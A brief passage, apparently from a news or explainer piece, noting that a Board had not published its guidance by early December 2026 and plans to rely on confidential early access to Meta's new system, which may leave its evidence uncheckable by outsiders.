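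The Board does not appear to have published its guidance by early December 2026. It plans to draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so the guidance may rest partly on evidence that outsiders can't check.
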